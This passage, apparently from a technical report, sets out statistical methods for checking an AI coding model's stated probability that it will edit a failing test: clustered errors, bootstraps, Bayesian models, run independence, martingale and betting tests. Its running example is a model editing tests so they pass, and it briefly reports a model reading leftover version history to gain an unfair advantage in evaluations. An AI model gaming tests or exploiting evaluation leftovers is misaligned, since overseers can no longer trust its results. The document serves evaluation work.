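The developer can also test the stated 10% without estimating ρ, by measuring directly how much the clusters vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for language-model benchmarks with related questions, such as several questions about one passage. The method is a clustered standard error, which economists have used for decades. For N runs, where y is 1 for an edit and 0 otherwise, it is

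SE = (1/N) × √[Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (y − r))²]

The inner sum is the number of edits in a cluster minus the number expected at the overall rate. In the example, the expected number is 2 per test, so the differences are −2, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5. Their squares add up to 44, so the standard error is √44/100, or 0.066, compared with 0.040 from the usual formula for independent runs.

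This works because multiplying out each square gives a squared term for every run and a product for every pair of runs in the same cluster. The squared terms add up to the ordinary variance, and the products are positive on average if the runs are positively correlated. Miller describes a sliding scale, from uncorrelated runs, where the products average roughly zero and the standard error is about the ordinary one, to runs that are copies of each other within a cluster, where the standard error is the one for as many observations as there are clusters.

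The correction can be large. For Anthropic models, Miller reports clustered standard errors that are 1.10 times the ordinary ones on the RACE-H benchmark, 1.88 times on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP. Dividing DROP's 9,622 questions, which come from 588 passages, by the square of 3.05 shows that they gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. These ratios don't apply to repeated runs of one task, because the clusters contain different questions.

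With few clusters, the formula understates the variance, partly because the overall rate r is calculated from the same clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes the standard adjustments. For a simple average over G clusters, these are to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1) and to use Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal curve. In the example, the standard error becomes 0.070, so the observed 20% is 1.43 standard errors above the stated 10%. The one-sided p-value is 0.093, compared with 0.002 from a binomial test that treats the 100 runs as independent.

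Because the clusters are all the same size, this is a t-test on ten observed rates. If the stated probabilities differ between tests, the developer can apply the method to the differences y − p and test whether their average is zero.

The correction is right for a claim about the average over the class. If the model had stated 10% separately for each of the ten tests, and runs of each test were independent, the differences between tests would be evidence against the predictions. At 10%, the probability of seven edits in ten runs of one test would be about 0.000009.

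Researchers have tested clustered standard errors in several simulations. In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025), 95% intervals that allowed for clusters contained the true value in 95% of 500 simulated datasets, while intervals that ignored clusters did so less often. But when Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks in 2025, clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have.

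No minimum number of clusters is always safe, and MacKinnon and colleagues reject the popular rule that 50 are enough. They say the t-test can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but unreliable with 200 or more if the clusters differ greatly. One or two very large clusters cause the worst problems. In an extreme simulation where one cluster held half the data, a 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis nearly 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters. A developer who plans the runs can avoid this problem by giving every cluster the same number of runs.

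Giving every test the same number of runs doesn't solve the problem of rare behaviour. If 10% of runs show an edit and each test has ten runs, a test can have at most one edit fewer than average but up to nine more. Samples that miss the few high-rate tests have both a low average and a small standard error. The method therefore produces too many findings that a stated probability is too high, and usually too few that it is too low. If no run shows an edit, the standard error is zero, as it is for the Wald interval.

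### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap is another way to measure the variation between clusters. A computer draws ten tests at random from the ten in the sample, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all ten runs of each test it draws and recalculates the overall rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the resulting rates estimates the uncertainty. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that does this for repeated answers to the same question.

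For a simple average with equal clusters, the bootstrap adds little to Miller's formula. In the example, both give a standard error of 0.066 before the formula's small-sample adjustment. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the area under the ROC curve.

It also fails in the same way when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on two sets of real results. One came from a small mathematics model answering problems built from templates, each of which yields many variants with different names and numbers. The other came from 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew small samples from each set and checked how often 95% intervals contained the score for the full set.

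| Sample | Clusters | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| 100 maths problems | 20 templates | 93% |
| 100 maths problems | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 programming tasks | 8 repositories | 91% |
| 40 programming tasks | 4 repositories | 82% |
| 40 programming tasks | 2 repositories | 53% |
| 40 programming tasks | 1 repository | 0% |

With ten templates, the bootstrap was still much better than ignoring the clusters, which gave 51% coverage. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that most bootstrap intervals were overconfident below 100 items, even without repeated runs, and advises against them at that size. Arawjo's software also includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves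 its validation to future work.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap instead, which keeps every cluster and randomly flips signs. At the stated 10%, each test in the example should have one edit, so the differences from that number are −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 6, which total 10. If these differences were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 1,024 ways of assigning signs would be equally likely. The total is at least 10 in 132 of them, so the p-value is 0.13. The method usually does better than the t-test in the regressions that economists run. But it assumes symmetry, which is doubtful here because a test can't have fewer than zero edits.

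### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model describes the overall rate and each cluster's rate together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends such models for evaluation data because they allow partial pooling, in which each cluster's estimate also uses data from the others. For example, if rates vary between tests according to a beta distribution with α = 0.9 and β = 8.1, the estimated rate for a test with x edits in ten runs is (x + 0.9)/19. A test with 7 edits gets an estimate of 42% instead of 70%, and a test with none gets 5% instead of 0%.

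Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model with unknown α and β. They write θ for the overall rate and d for α + β, so that ρ is 1/(d + 1). Before seeing the data, they treat all values of θ as equally likely and give d an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. They draw thousands of pairs of θ and d from these distributions and weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ, and the developer can check whether it contains the stated 10%.

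In their simulations of clustered data, only this method had correct coverage at every sample size. However, the comparison favours it, because they generated the data from the same model the method assumes, with rates drawn from the same starting distributions. This guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. They also tried mismatched starting distributions, which is more relevant to a developer, who can't know the true distribution. In those tests, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as intervals based on the central limit theorem.

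The starting distribution for d matters a lot when there are few clusters. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 implies a 50% chance that ρ is above 0.59 and only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that it is below 0.1. A developer who expects weak correlation would get needlessly wide intervals with it. With a single cluster, the data contain no information about ρ, so the starting distribution determines how much the 20 runs count. The model will still produce an interval, but the output won't show that most of its width comes from the starting distribution.

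### When to correct and when only to bound

A correction is justified when the correlation, ρ, is estimated from enough suitable clusters, which need not be the ones the developer is testing. Qiu estimated ρ from separate data (15 mathematics questions or ten SWE-bench submissions) and widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems per cluster. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98%, even for samples from only ten templates or a single repository.

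For the coding model, the equivalent is a pilot study. The developer runs the same task, or very similar ones, on many versions of the model or in many sessions, depending on what the 20 runs share. The pilot should use the same settings and a behaviour with a similar rate. The estimate of ρ will be rough, so it is safer to use the top of its plausible range in the beta-binomial test. If that range is 0.01 to 0.05, the p-value for 7 edits is at most 0.027 and the developer can reject the stated 10%. If the range reaches 0.2, the developer can't reject it, because the p-value could be 0.090.

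A correction that works for an average may not work for other quantities. When Qiu used the same method for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage with ten templates was only 76%. A developer who asks whether a model will edit the test at least once in 16 runs would therefore need a separate check.

Without a pilot, the clustered t-test is a reasonable choice if there are many independent clusters of equal size, and comparing it with a hierarchical model is a useful check. Mandujano Reyes shows that Miller's formula and a mixed model with one variance for all clusters agree when the correlation is the same in every cluster. A large difference between them suggests that some clusters are much more correlated than others, in which case Miller's formula is safer because it doesn't assume a common correlation.

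The developer must also choose clusters that are independent of each other. If several failing tests come from the same repository, clustering by test may be too fine. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a check from labour economics, in which researchers add a meaningless random variable to a model of earnings and count how often it appears significant. When they clustered by units smaller than US states, it appeared significant far too often. Larger clusters reduce this risk, but there are fewer of them.

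With only a handful of clusters and no pilot, a bound is easier to defend. If the ten tests are independent and the stated 10% is correct, Hoeffding's bound on the chance of an average rate of 20% or more is 0.64. The clustered t-test gave 0.093 from the same runs, and the difference comes entirely from the t-test's approximation of how the average varies. For the original 20 runs, with no outside information about ρ, only the worst-case bounds are available. These are 0.286 under any kind of dependence, or about 0.19 if the runs share a hidden rate and are otherwise independent.

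## Are repeated runs of the same model independent in practice?

The worst-case bounds allow for any correlation between runs, but a developer who controls the setup can often rule most of it out. If each run starts in a new conversation with a clean copy of the program, the model samples its outputs afresh and nothing carries over from one run to the next. Repeated runs of one prompt should then be nearly independent, and the few existing measurements support this.

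The developer could instead spread the 20 runs over several prompts. Some prompts make an edit more likely than others do, so two runs of the same prompt will agree more often than two runs of different prompts. Alternatively, the developer could have the model make 20 choices in one conversation, or in separate conversations with a shared memory. Each response then becomes part of the input for later ones, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out.

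Repeated choices within one conversation can add little information. Suppose the model copies its previous choice 80% of the time and otherwise decides afresh, with a 10% chance of an edit. Each choice still has a 10% chance of being an edit overall, but 20 choices estimate that rate only about as precisely as three independent runs. A longer conversation helps because earlier choices lose their influence, but it takes about nine more choices to add as much information as one independent run.

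### What separate runs can still share

Runs in separate conversations may still not be independent if they share files or machines. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make runs fail together. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. In the running example, leftover files could also cause negative correlation. If one run edits the test and the developer doesn't restore the file, the test already passes in the next run, so there is nothing to edit.

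The machines used for a test affect its results, so twenty runs on one set-up all share that set-up's effect. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

Some caches return a stored answer, which makes a repeated run a copy of an earlier one. Others store only the processed prompt, which leaves the model's choices random. If two of the seven edits were copies of a third, the developer would have only 5 edits in 18 separate runs, and the p-value would rise from 0.0024 to 0.028.

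Runs can also share a model version that the provider may later replace. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models without changing their names. He cites an audit that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. When Kaplan tested an unmodified open model, the share of aligned answers varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The difference nearly disappeared when he excluded replies that took no position, so it may have come from how those replies were scored.

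Repeated runs also share a scorer. If it wrongly counts harmless changes to the test file as edits, it will do so in every run, and more runs won't average the error out. Kaplan's scorer gave the same label 98.5% of the time when rerun on the same 600 replies, but a scorer can be consistently wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. Among items with the same correct rating, the correlation between repeated ratings was 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings gave only as much information as one or two independent ones. Checking a sample of runs by hand is therefore more useful than rerunning the same scorer.

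Finally, all 20 runs usually share the wording of the prompt. For most of his questions, Kaplan had another model write six paraphrases, which he treated as a cluster. Correlation between answers to the paraphrases made the variance of his comparisons up to three times as large.

Runs that share a wording or model version are correlated only if the stated 10% is meant to hold across wordings or versions. In either case, leftover files, stored answers and earlier messages let one run affect another.

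### Fresh runs of one prompt

*When More Sampling Hurts* estimates the correlation ρ between repeated runs of a fixed prompt, using a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, answers 500 competition mathematics problems. The model answers each problem 256 times in each of five sessions. If something about a session affected the success rate on a problem, the five rates for that problem would vary more than binomial sampling alone would produce. They did, but only very slightly, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.0007 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009).

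At that correlation, 20 runs are equivalent to 19.7 independent ones, and the p-value for 7 edits rises only from 0.0024 to 0.0026. However, the model was small and used no tools. The method also can't detect anything that all five sessions had in common.

Most other studies assume this kind of independence without measuring it. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They acknowledge that caching by the provider, or changes in how it serves the model, would violate their assumption that runs of a problem are independent. They sent the five requests for each problem in a single batch and don't know in what order the provider processed them, so they could check for effects tied to a run's label but not for drift over time.

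### Agents and temperature 0

Agents that use tools take many steps, and runs can diverge at any of them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task.

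Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so in theory every run of a prompt gives the same output. In practice, the share of tasks solved still varied from pass to pass, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. The same agents varied no more than this at their usual temperatures. Rounding errors in the model's arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is the most probable.

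One changed token can alter the rest of a run. In two runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a change to Django, a web framework, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

Repeated runs at temperature 0 can vary much less when the answers are short. *GYROval* (2026) presents models with 225 short scenarios about values, and its repeated runs at temperature 0 were nearly identical. Treating all 6,750 runs, rather than the 225 scenarios, as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Rounding errors probably have fewer chances to change the outcome when an answer is short. If a model acts the same way every time it gets a prompt, its long-run rate of a behaviour on that prompt is either 0% or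 100%, so a prediction of 10% can only express the model's doubt about which.

The results of Bjarnason and colleagues can also help detect shocks that affect a whole pass, such as an overloaded server that makes every task harder. Such a shock would make the number of solved tasks vary more between passes than if the runs were independent. Bjarnason and colleagues don't make this comparison, so the calculation below uses their published figures.

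If every task had the same success rate r, the standard deviation of the share solved would be √(r(1 − r)/500). This is 1.7 to 2.2 points for the 12 combinations, and the observed values are all lower, at 0.7 to 1.8 points. But differences in difficulty between tasks reduce the variance for a fixed set of tasks, so the binomial value is too high a benchmark and a shock could go undetected.

For two of the combinations, the paper gives enough detail to correct for this. Write θ for a task's success rate and u for θ(1 − θ), the variance of one attempt. Five independent attempts at a task give mixed results with probability

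1 − θ⁵ − (1 − θ)⁵ = 5u − 5u²

For the model DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, an estimated 52.9% of tasks would be solved at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. The difference, 37.4%, is the share with mixed results, so the mean of u minus the mean of u² is 0.374/5, or 0.0748. Because u lies between 0 and 1/4, the mean of u² is at least the square of the mean of u and at most a quarter of it. The mean of u must therefore be between 0.081 and 0.100. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives the standard deviation to expect from independent runs:

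| Agent | Observed standard deviation | Binomial value | Expected for independent runs of these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 to 1.2 points |

The observed values are close to what independent runs would produce, so these two agents show no clear sign of shared shocks. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so shocks with a standard deviation of up to about 2 points could have gone unnoticed. But shocks of that size would produce a correlation of only about 0.002 between two runs in the same pass, which hardly matters for a test with 20 runs.

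These figures are for solving tasks, and a model's choice to edit a test might depend more on something the runs share. Still, they are some evidence that a developer can treat fresh runs of one agent task as nearly independent, as long as each starts from a clean environment.

### Runs across different prompts

Correlations are far higher when researchers pool runs from different prompts. *When More Sampling Hurts* also analyses logs in which two larger Llama models attempted each of a set of mathematics problems 10,000 times. The correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.41 to 0.61, depending on the model and the benchmark. This does not contradict the figure of 0.0007, because the two correlations answer different questions. If ρ_b is the correlation due to differences between problems and ρ_w is the correlation that remains once the problem is fixed, the pooled correlation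 is

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w

In the log with five sessions, ρ_b was 0.402 and ρ_w was 0.0007, which gives a correlation of 0.402, compared with 0.401 when measured directly. Nearly all of this correlation arose because some problems are harder than others.

Predictions about one prompt call for the correlation that remains between runs once the prompt is fixed, while predictions about a class of situations call for the pooled correlation. If the pooled correlation is 0.5, 20 runs of a single prompt give as much information about the rate across the class as 1.9 independent runs. Two runs of each of ten prompts are equivalent to 13.3 independent runs, and one run of each of 20 prompts is equivalent to 20.

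Several other studies have measured correlations of this kind. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran models up to 64 times on questions from GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models answer survey questions in the role of 340 respondents, ten times each. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) grouped autonomous agents' sessions by software repository and measured three behaviours it calls divergence, omission and repair.

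| What the runs share | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematics problem | 0.41 to 0.61 | *When More Sampling Hurts* |
| A programming problem | 0.59 to 0.95 | Zhou and colleagues |
| A GAIA question | 0.30 to 0.77 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| A FRAMES question | 0.50 to 0.74 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| A simulated survey respondent | 0.60 to 0.98 | *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* |
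| A sycophancy prompt | 0.17 | *The Granularity Gap* |
| A software repository | 0.08 to 0.16 | *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* |

The last two rows are the closest to a choice such as editing a test, and they have the lowest figures. The sycophancy figure pools eight model variants under three sets of instructions, which probably makes it lower than it would be for repeated runs of one model. Even so, it means that the 8,830 responses are equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones. The repository figures are for different sessions in the same repository, so they don't measure how strongly repeated runs of one task would agree.

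The GAIA and FRAMES figures measure how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between questions, so they could be high even if all the runs of each question were independent. Mustahsan and colleagues use them to measure an agent's consistency, which can mislead. On the hardest level of GAIA, the correlation was 0.63 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, which they take as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. But their variance figures imply that GPT-5's outcomes on a given question varied about twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's correlation was low because it solved only 6.6% of these questions on average and failed most of them nearly every time, so its outcomes differed little between questions.

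Their estimates also depend on the number of runs. For GPT-4o on that level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, because the estimates use the spread of the questions' average scores without subtracting the part due to chance. The analysis-of-variance estimator subtracts that part, so it is a better choice when each prompt has only a few runs.

Zhou and colleagues calculated an ordinary binomial interval from all 495 runs of each model, ignoring the difference between one set of prompts and a wider class. The interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems of the same kind. It was about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems only.

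### A protocol for testing a self-prediction

The developer should first decide whether the target rate is for one exact prompt or an average over a class, such as "failing tests in Python projects, with this model version and these tools". If it is for one prompt, the developer can run that prompt many times, each time in a fresh environment, and use the exact binomial test, but a class needs more planning.

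Next, the developer asks the model to predict that rate in a separate conversation. If memory persists between conversations, the developer should turn it off so the prediction can't influence the runs.

For a class of prompts, it is better to run many prompts a few times each than a few prompts many times. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 400 runs, where the variance between prompts is five times the variance within them. Running 100 prompts four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten prompts 40 times each. If the total number of runs is the only limit, one run per prompt is the most precise design, but it can't be used to estimate the correlation between runs of the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a rough estimate, with an average error of about 0.1. On their benchmark, repeating a problem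 also became cost-effective once adding a new one cost more than about 3.5 runs. Realistic failing tests can easily cost that much to build.

The developer should start each run from a clean copy of the environment, disable stored answers, and run the prompts in random order. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recommends recording where conversations begin and end, their order, when the system resets, and which services and clusters each response belongs to. For the coding model, the repository, model version, server, time and scorer version are also worth recording. The developer should finish testing a prediction about one version before the provider replaces that version, but should spread the runs over several months if the prediction is about the model as users will encounter it during that period.

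Before the first run, the developer should fix the number of prompts and runs, the clusters, the direction and threshold of the test, and how to count runs that crash. A planned check in which no difference should appear is also useful. Kaplan sampled every model configuration twice and compared the two samples. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. The developer can likewise compare an early round of runs with a later one on the same prompts. A larger difference than expected by chance suggests that something changed between the rounds.

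The final step is to report the result under more than one assumption about correlation. Suppose the model's predicted average rate for the class is 10%. The developer draws one failing test from each of 40 repositories, runs the model three times on each, and finds 30 edits in 120 runs, or 25%.

| Assumption | Chance of 30 or more edits if the 10% is right |
|---|---|
| None about correlation (Markov's bound) | at most 0.40 |
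| The 40 tests are independent, with any correlation within each (Hoeffding's bound) | at most 0.025 |
| The 40 tests are independent, with beta-binomial rates and ρ = 0.5 | below 0.001 |
| All 120 runs are independent | about 0.000002 |

The last row is wrong for a prediction about a class, because runs of the same test are correlated, but it shows how much the correction matters. The second and third rows both reject the 10%, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the beta-binomial model or the value of ρ. It still assumes that the 40 tests are independent of each other, which is why the developer took them from different repositories.

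## Can self-predictions revised after every run be tested without assuming independence?

They can, if the model receives the outcome of each run before it predicts the next one. The developer uses two instances of the coding model. The acting instance attempts the task in a new conversation each time, with no information about earlier runs. The predicting instance is given the outcomes of all earlier runs and states the probability that the next one will show an edit. After 20 runs, the developer has 20 predictions to test instead of one.

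In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) call this a rolling-event sequence because each prediction is about a new outcome. Fixed-event sequences, in which the forecaster keeps revising a prediction of the same outcome, need a different test. Barkan and colleagues collected fixed-event sequences by asking models for a new estimate after every step of one long task.

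The more sure the model was of its original 10% prediction, the less it should revise it. Suppose its initial uncertainty about its own rate follows a beta distribution with α = 0.9 and β = 8.1, which has a mean of 10%. After r edits in n runs, it should state a probability of (r + 0.9)/(n + 9).

| Run | Stated probability | Outcome | Error (outcome minus prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | no edit | −0.10 |
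| 2 | 9.0% | edit | +0.91 |
| 3 | 17.3% | edit | +0.83 |
| 4 | 24.2% | no edit | −0.24 |
| 5 | 22.3% | edit | +0.78 |

After three edits in five runs, the prediction for the sixth is 3.9/14, or about 28%. A model certain that the rate was 10% would still predict 10%.

### Conditional calibration

The predictions are conditionally calibrated if each one matches the probability of the event given the outcomes of all earlier runs. Wilkinson and Ferro's definition also conditions on the earlier predictions and the current one. So if the model predicts a 28% chance of an edit after three edits in five runs, the sixth run must have a 28% chance of an edit given that history.

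Each error y − p then averages zero, whatever happened before. The running total of the errors is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its current value. The errors are also uncorrelated, because once the earlier of two runs is over, its error is a fixed number and the later error still averages zero, so the product of the two averages zero. This removes from the variance of the total error the covariance terms that inflated the variance of the edit count in correlated runs.

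The outcomes can still be correlated, but then earlier edits are evidence about later ones, and a conditionally calibrated model's predictions already take them into account. Correlation rather than miscalibration could therefore explain seven edits after a single prediction of 10%, but not if the model was shown each edit and kept predicting 10%.

A prediction that never changes can be conditionally calibrated only if the runs are independent, as Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). The probability of any sequence of outcomes is the product of each outcome's probability given the earlier outcomes. If the probability of an edit is always 10% given the earlier outcomes, this product is the same as for independent runs. The exact binomial p-value of 0.0024 is therefore correct for a model that states 10% before every run.

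Whether the predictions in the table are calibrated depends on whether the task's long-run rate is treated as fixed or as drawn from a distribution. If the rate is fixed at 35% and the runs are independent, the right prediction before every run is 35%, whatever the earlier outcomes, and the first few predictions in the table are too low. The table's predictions are conditionally calibrated on average over a class of tasks whose rates follow the beta distribution. Twenty runs of one task are a single draw from that class, but they can still discredit the predictions if the task behaves in a way that would be very rare in the class.

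### Testing the total error

Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, describe a test that Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid published in 1993. It gives each run a weight ξ, which the developer must fix before seeing that run's outcome:

z = Σξ(y − p) / √Σξ²p(1 − p)

Under mild conditions on the weights, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution when there are many runs. Setting every weight ξ to 1 gives the earlier test of the total count for independent runs, and setting ξ = 1 − 2p gives Spiegelhalter's test. Both tests therefore still work for correlated runs, as long as the model receives each outcome before its next prediction.

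Suppose the seven edits occur in runs 2, 3, 5, 9, 12, 15 and 19. If the model revises its predictions as in the table, its probabilities add up to 4.79, so there are 2.21 more edits than predicted. The variance is 3.58, z is 1.17 and the one-sided p-value is 0.12, so the seven edits don't refute these predictions, even though they refute a steady prediction of 10%.

The weights can also select a subset of runs, by being 1 for those runs and 0 for the rest. Whether a run is included can depend on earlier outcomes but not on its own, because otherwise one could select only the runs without an edit and make the observed rate of edits zero. Dawid proves that a forecaster who gets feedback and follows the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated in the long run on any subset chosen this way.

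Dawid uses this to show the error of a forecaster who treats the outcomes as independent with an unknown rate, and so predicts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r occurrences in n trials. These forecasts match the overall frequency in almost any process where that frequency converges. But suppose leftover files make each run copy the previous choice 80% of the time, as in the earlier example of choices within one conversation. The forecasts will converge to the overall rate of 10%, but the actual chance of an edit is 82% after an edit and 2% otherwise. Testing only the runs that follow an edit reveals the error.

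### The Azuma–Hoeffding bound

With few runs the normal approximation is unreliable, but Hoeffding's bound also holds for martingales. Hoeffding noted this in 1963, and Kazuoki Azuma published a version in 1967. Each error lies between −p and 1 − p, a range of length 1, and averages zero given the past. For any positive t, the average of exp(t(y − p)) given the past is then at most exp(t²/8), whatever p is. Taking the runs one at a time, from the last to the first, shows that the average of exp(t × total error) is at most exp(nt²/8). By the argument behind the Chernoff bound, the chance that the total error is at least a is at most exp(nt²/8 − ta). This is smallest at t = 4a/n, which gives

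P(total error ≥ a) ≤ exp(−2a²/n)

If the stated 10% never changes, the bound for seven edits is 0.082, the same as for independent runs. For the revised predictions above, the excess of 2.21 gives a bound of 0.61. Rejection at the 5% level requires an excess of about 5.5 edits in 20 runs or 17.3 in 200. The required excess grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the bound is more useful in long sequences.

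### Betting against the predictions

Another approach treats the stated probabilities as betting odds. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a Forecaster states probabilities and a Skeptic bets against them. If the probabilities are right, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

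Suppose the developer starts with one unit of money and suspects that the true rate of edits is 30% when the model predicts 10%. A bet on 30% multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3 if the run shows an edit and by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 if it doesn't. If the 10% prediction is right, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is 35%, the average multiplier is about 1.56.

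The multiplier is an e-value, a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 if the prediction is calibrated. When the developer stakes all the money on every run, the multipliers themselves multiply. After 7 edits in 20 runs against a steady 10%, the developer has

3⁷ × (7/9)¹³ ≈ 83

Vovk and Wang (2020) show in *E-values* that such a product is an e-value if each factor averages at most 1 given the earlier ones. Conditional calibration guarantees this without independence. By Markov's inequality, if the predictions are conditionally calibrated, the chance of scoring 83 or more is at most 1/83, so 1/83 (about 0.012) is a valid p-value. Vovk and Wang also repeat a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which classes scores between about 32 and 100 as very strong evidence and higher scores as decisive.

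A bet on a rate q against the model's current prediction p multiplies the money by q/p after a run with an edit and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a run without one, so the odds change whenever the model revises p. Against the revised predictions, the same bet on 30% turns one unit into only 7.8, and most of that gain comes from the first five runs, before the predictions had adjusted.

These bets are closely related to the error totals, because each multiplier equals 1 + λ(y − p), where λ sets the size of the bet. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, λ is about 2.2.

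Using only bets of this kind does not weaken the test. *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (2026) proves that for any score that stays valid no matter when testing stops, there is a product of such bets, each chosen from past observations, that is always at least as large.

### Stopping at any time

A developer who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every run gets more chances to reject a correct prediction. Suppose a predicted rate of 10% is correct, the runs are independent, and the developer rejects the prediction if the p-value is 5% or less. A single exact binomial test after 20 runs falsely rejects the prediction 4.3% of the time. If the developer instead tests after every run and stops at the first rejection, the false rejection rate over those 20 runs is 9.1%, and it keeps rising as runs are added. This habit is common. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous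 survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

The betting score doesn't have this problem. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits the chance that the score ever reaches a given level:

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a 5% test, the level is 20. The inequality holds because quitting a fair game can't make it profitable on average. If the developer stops betting once the amount reaches 20, the expected final amount is still at most 1. If q is the chance of reaching 20, those cases alone contribute 20q to the average, so q is at most 1/20.

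With edits in runs 2, 3, 5, 9, 12, 15 and 19, the score against a constant prediction of 10% first passes 20 after run 9, when it reaches 23. The developer can reject the prediction then and skip the remaining 11 runs, or they can continue, because the inequality covers the highest score reached at any time. The highest score here is 107, after run 19, which gives a p-value of 0.0093. If the score were only 15 after 20 runs, they could add more runs without correction. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same inequality to monitor a model's calibration indefinitely while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

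The highest score can reveal miscalibration even when the final score does not. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, tested weather forecasts for 22 German stations. For one-day forecasts of wind gusts at Schwerin, the score exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011, then fell almost to zero by the end of the data. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed, so a histogram of the whole period made them look nearly calibrated. The peak score is still enough to reject calibration, with a p-value below one in ten million.

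### Choosing the bet

The developer has to choose each bet before seeing the outcome, and the choice affects how much evidence the same runs provide:

| Rate bet on, against a steady 10% | Multiplier after an edit | Multiplier after no edit | Score after 7 edits in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.94 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.89 | 28 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.78 | 83 |
| 35% | 3.5 | 0.72 | 94 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 38 |
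| 70% | 7 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

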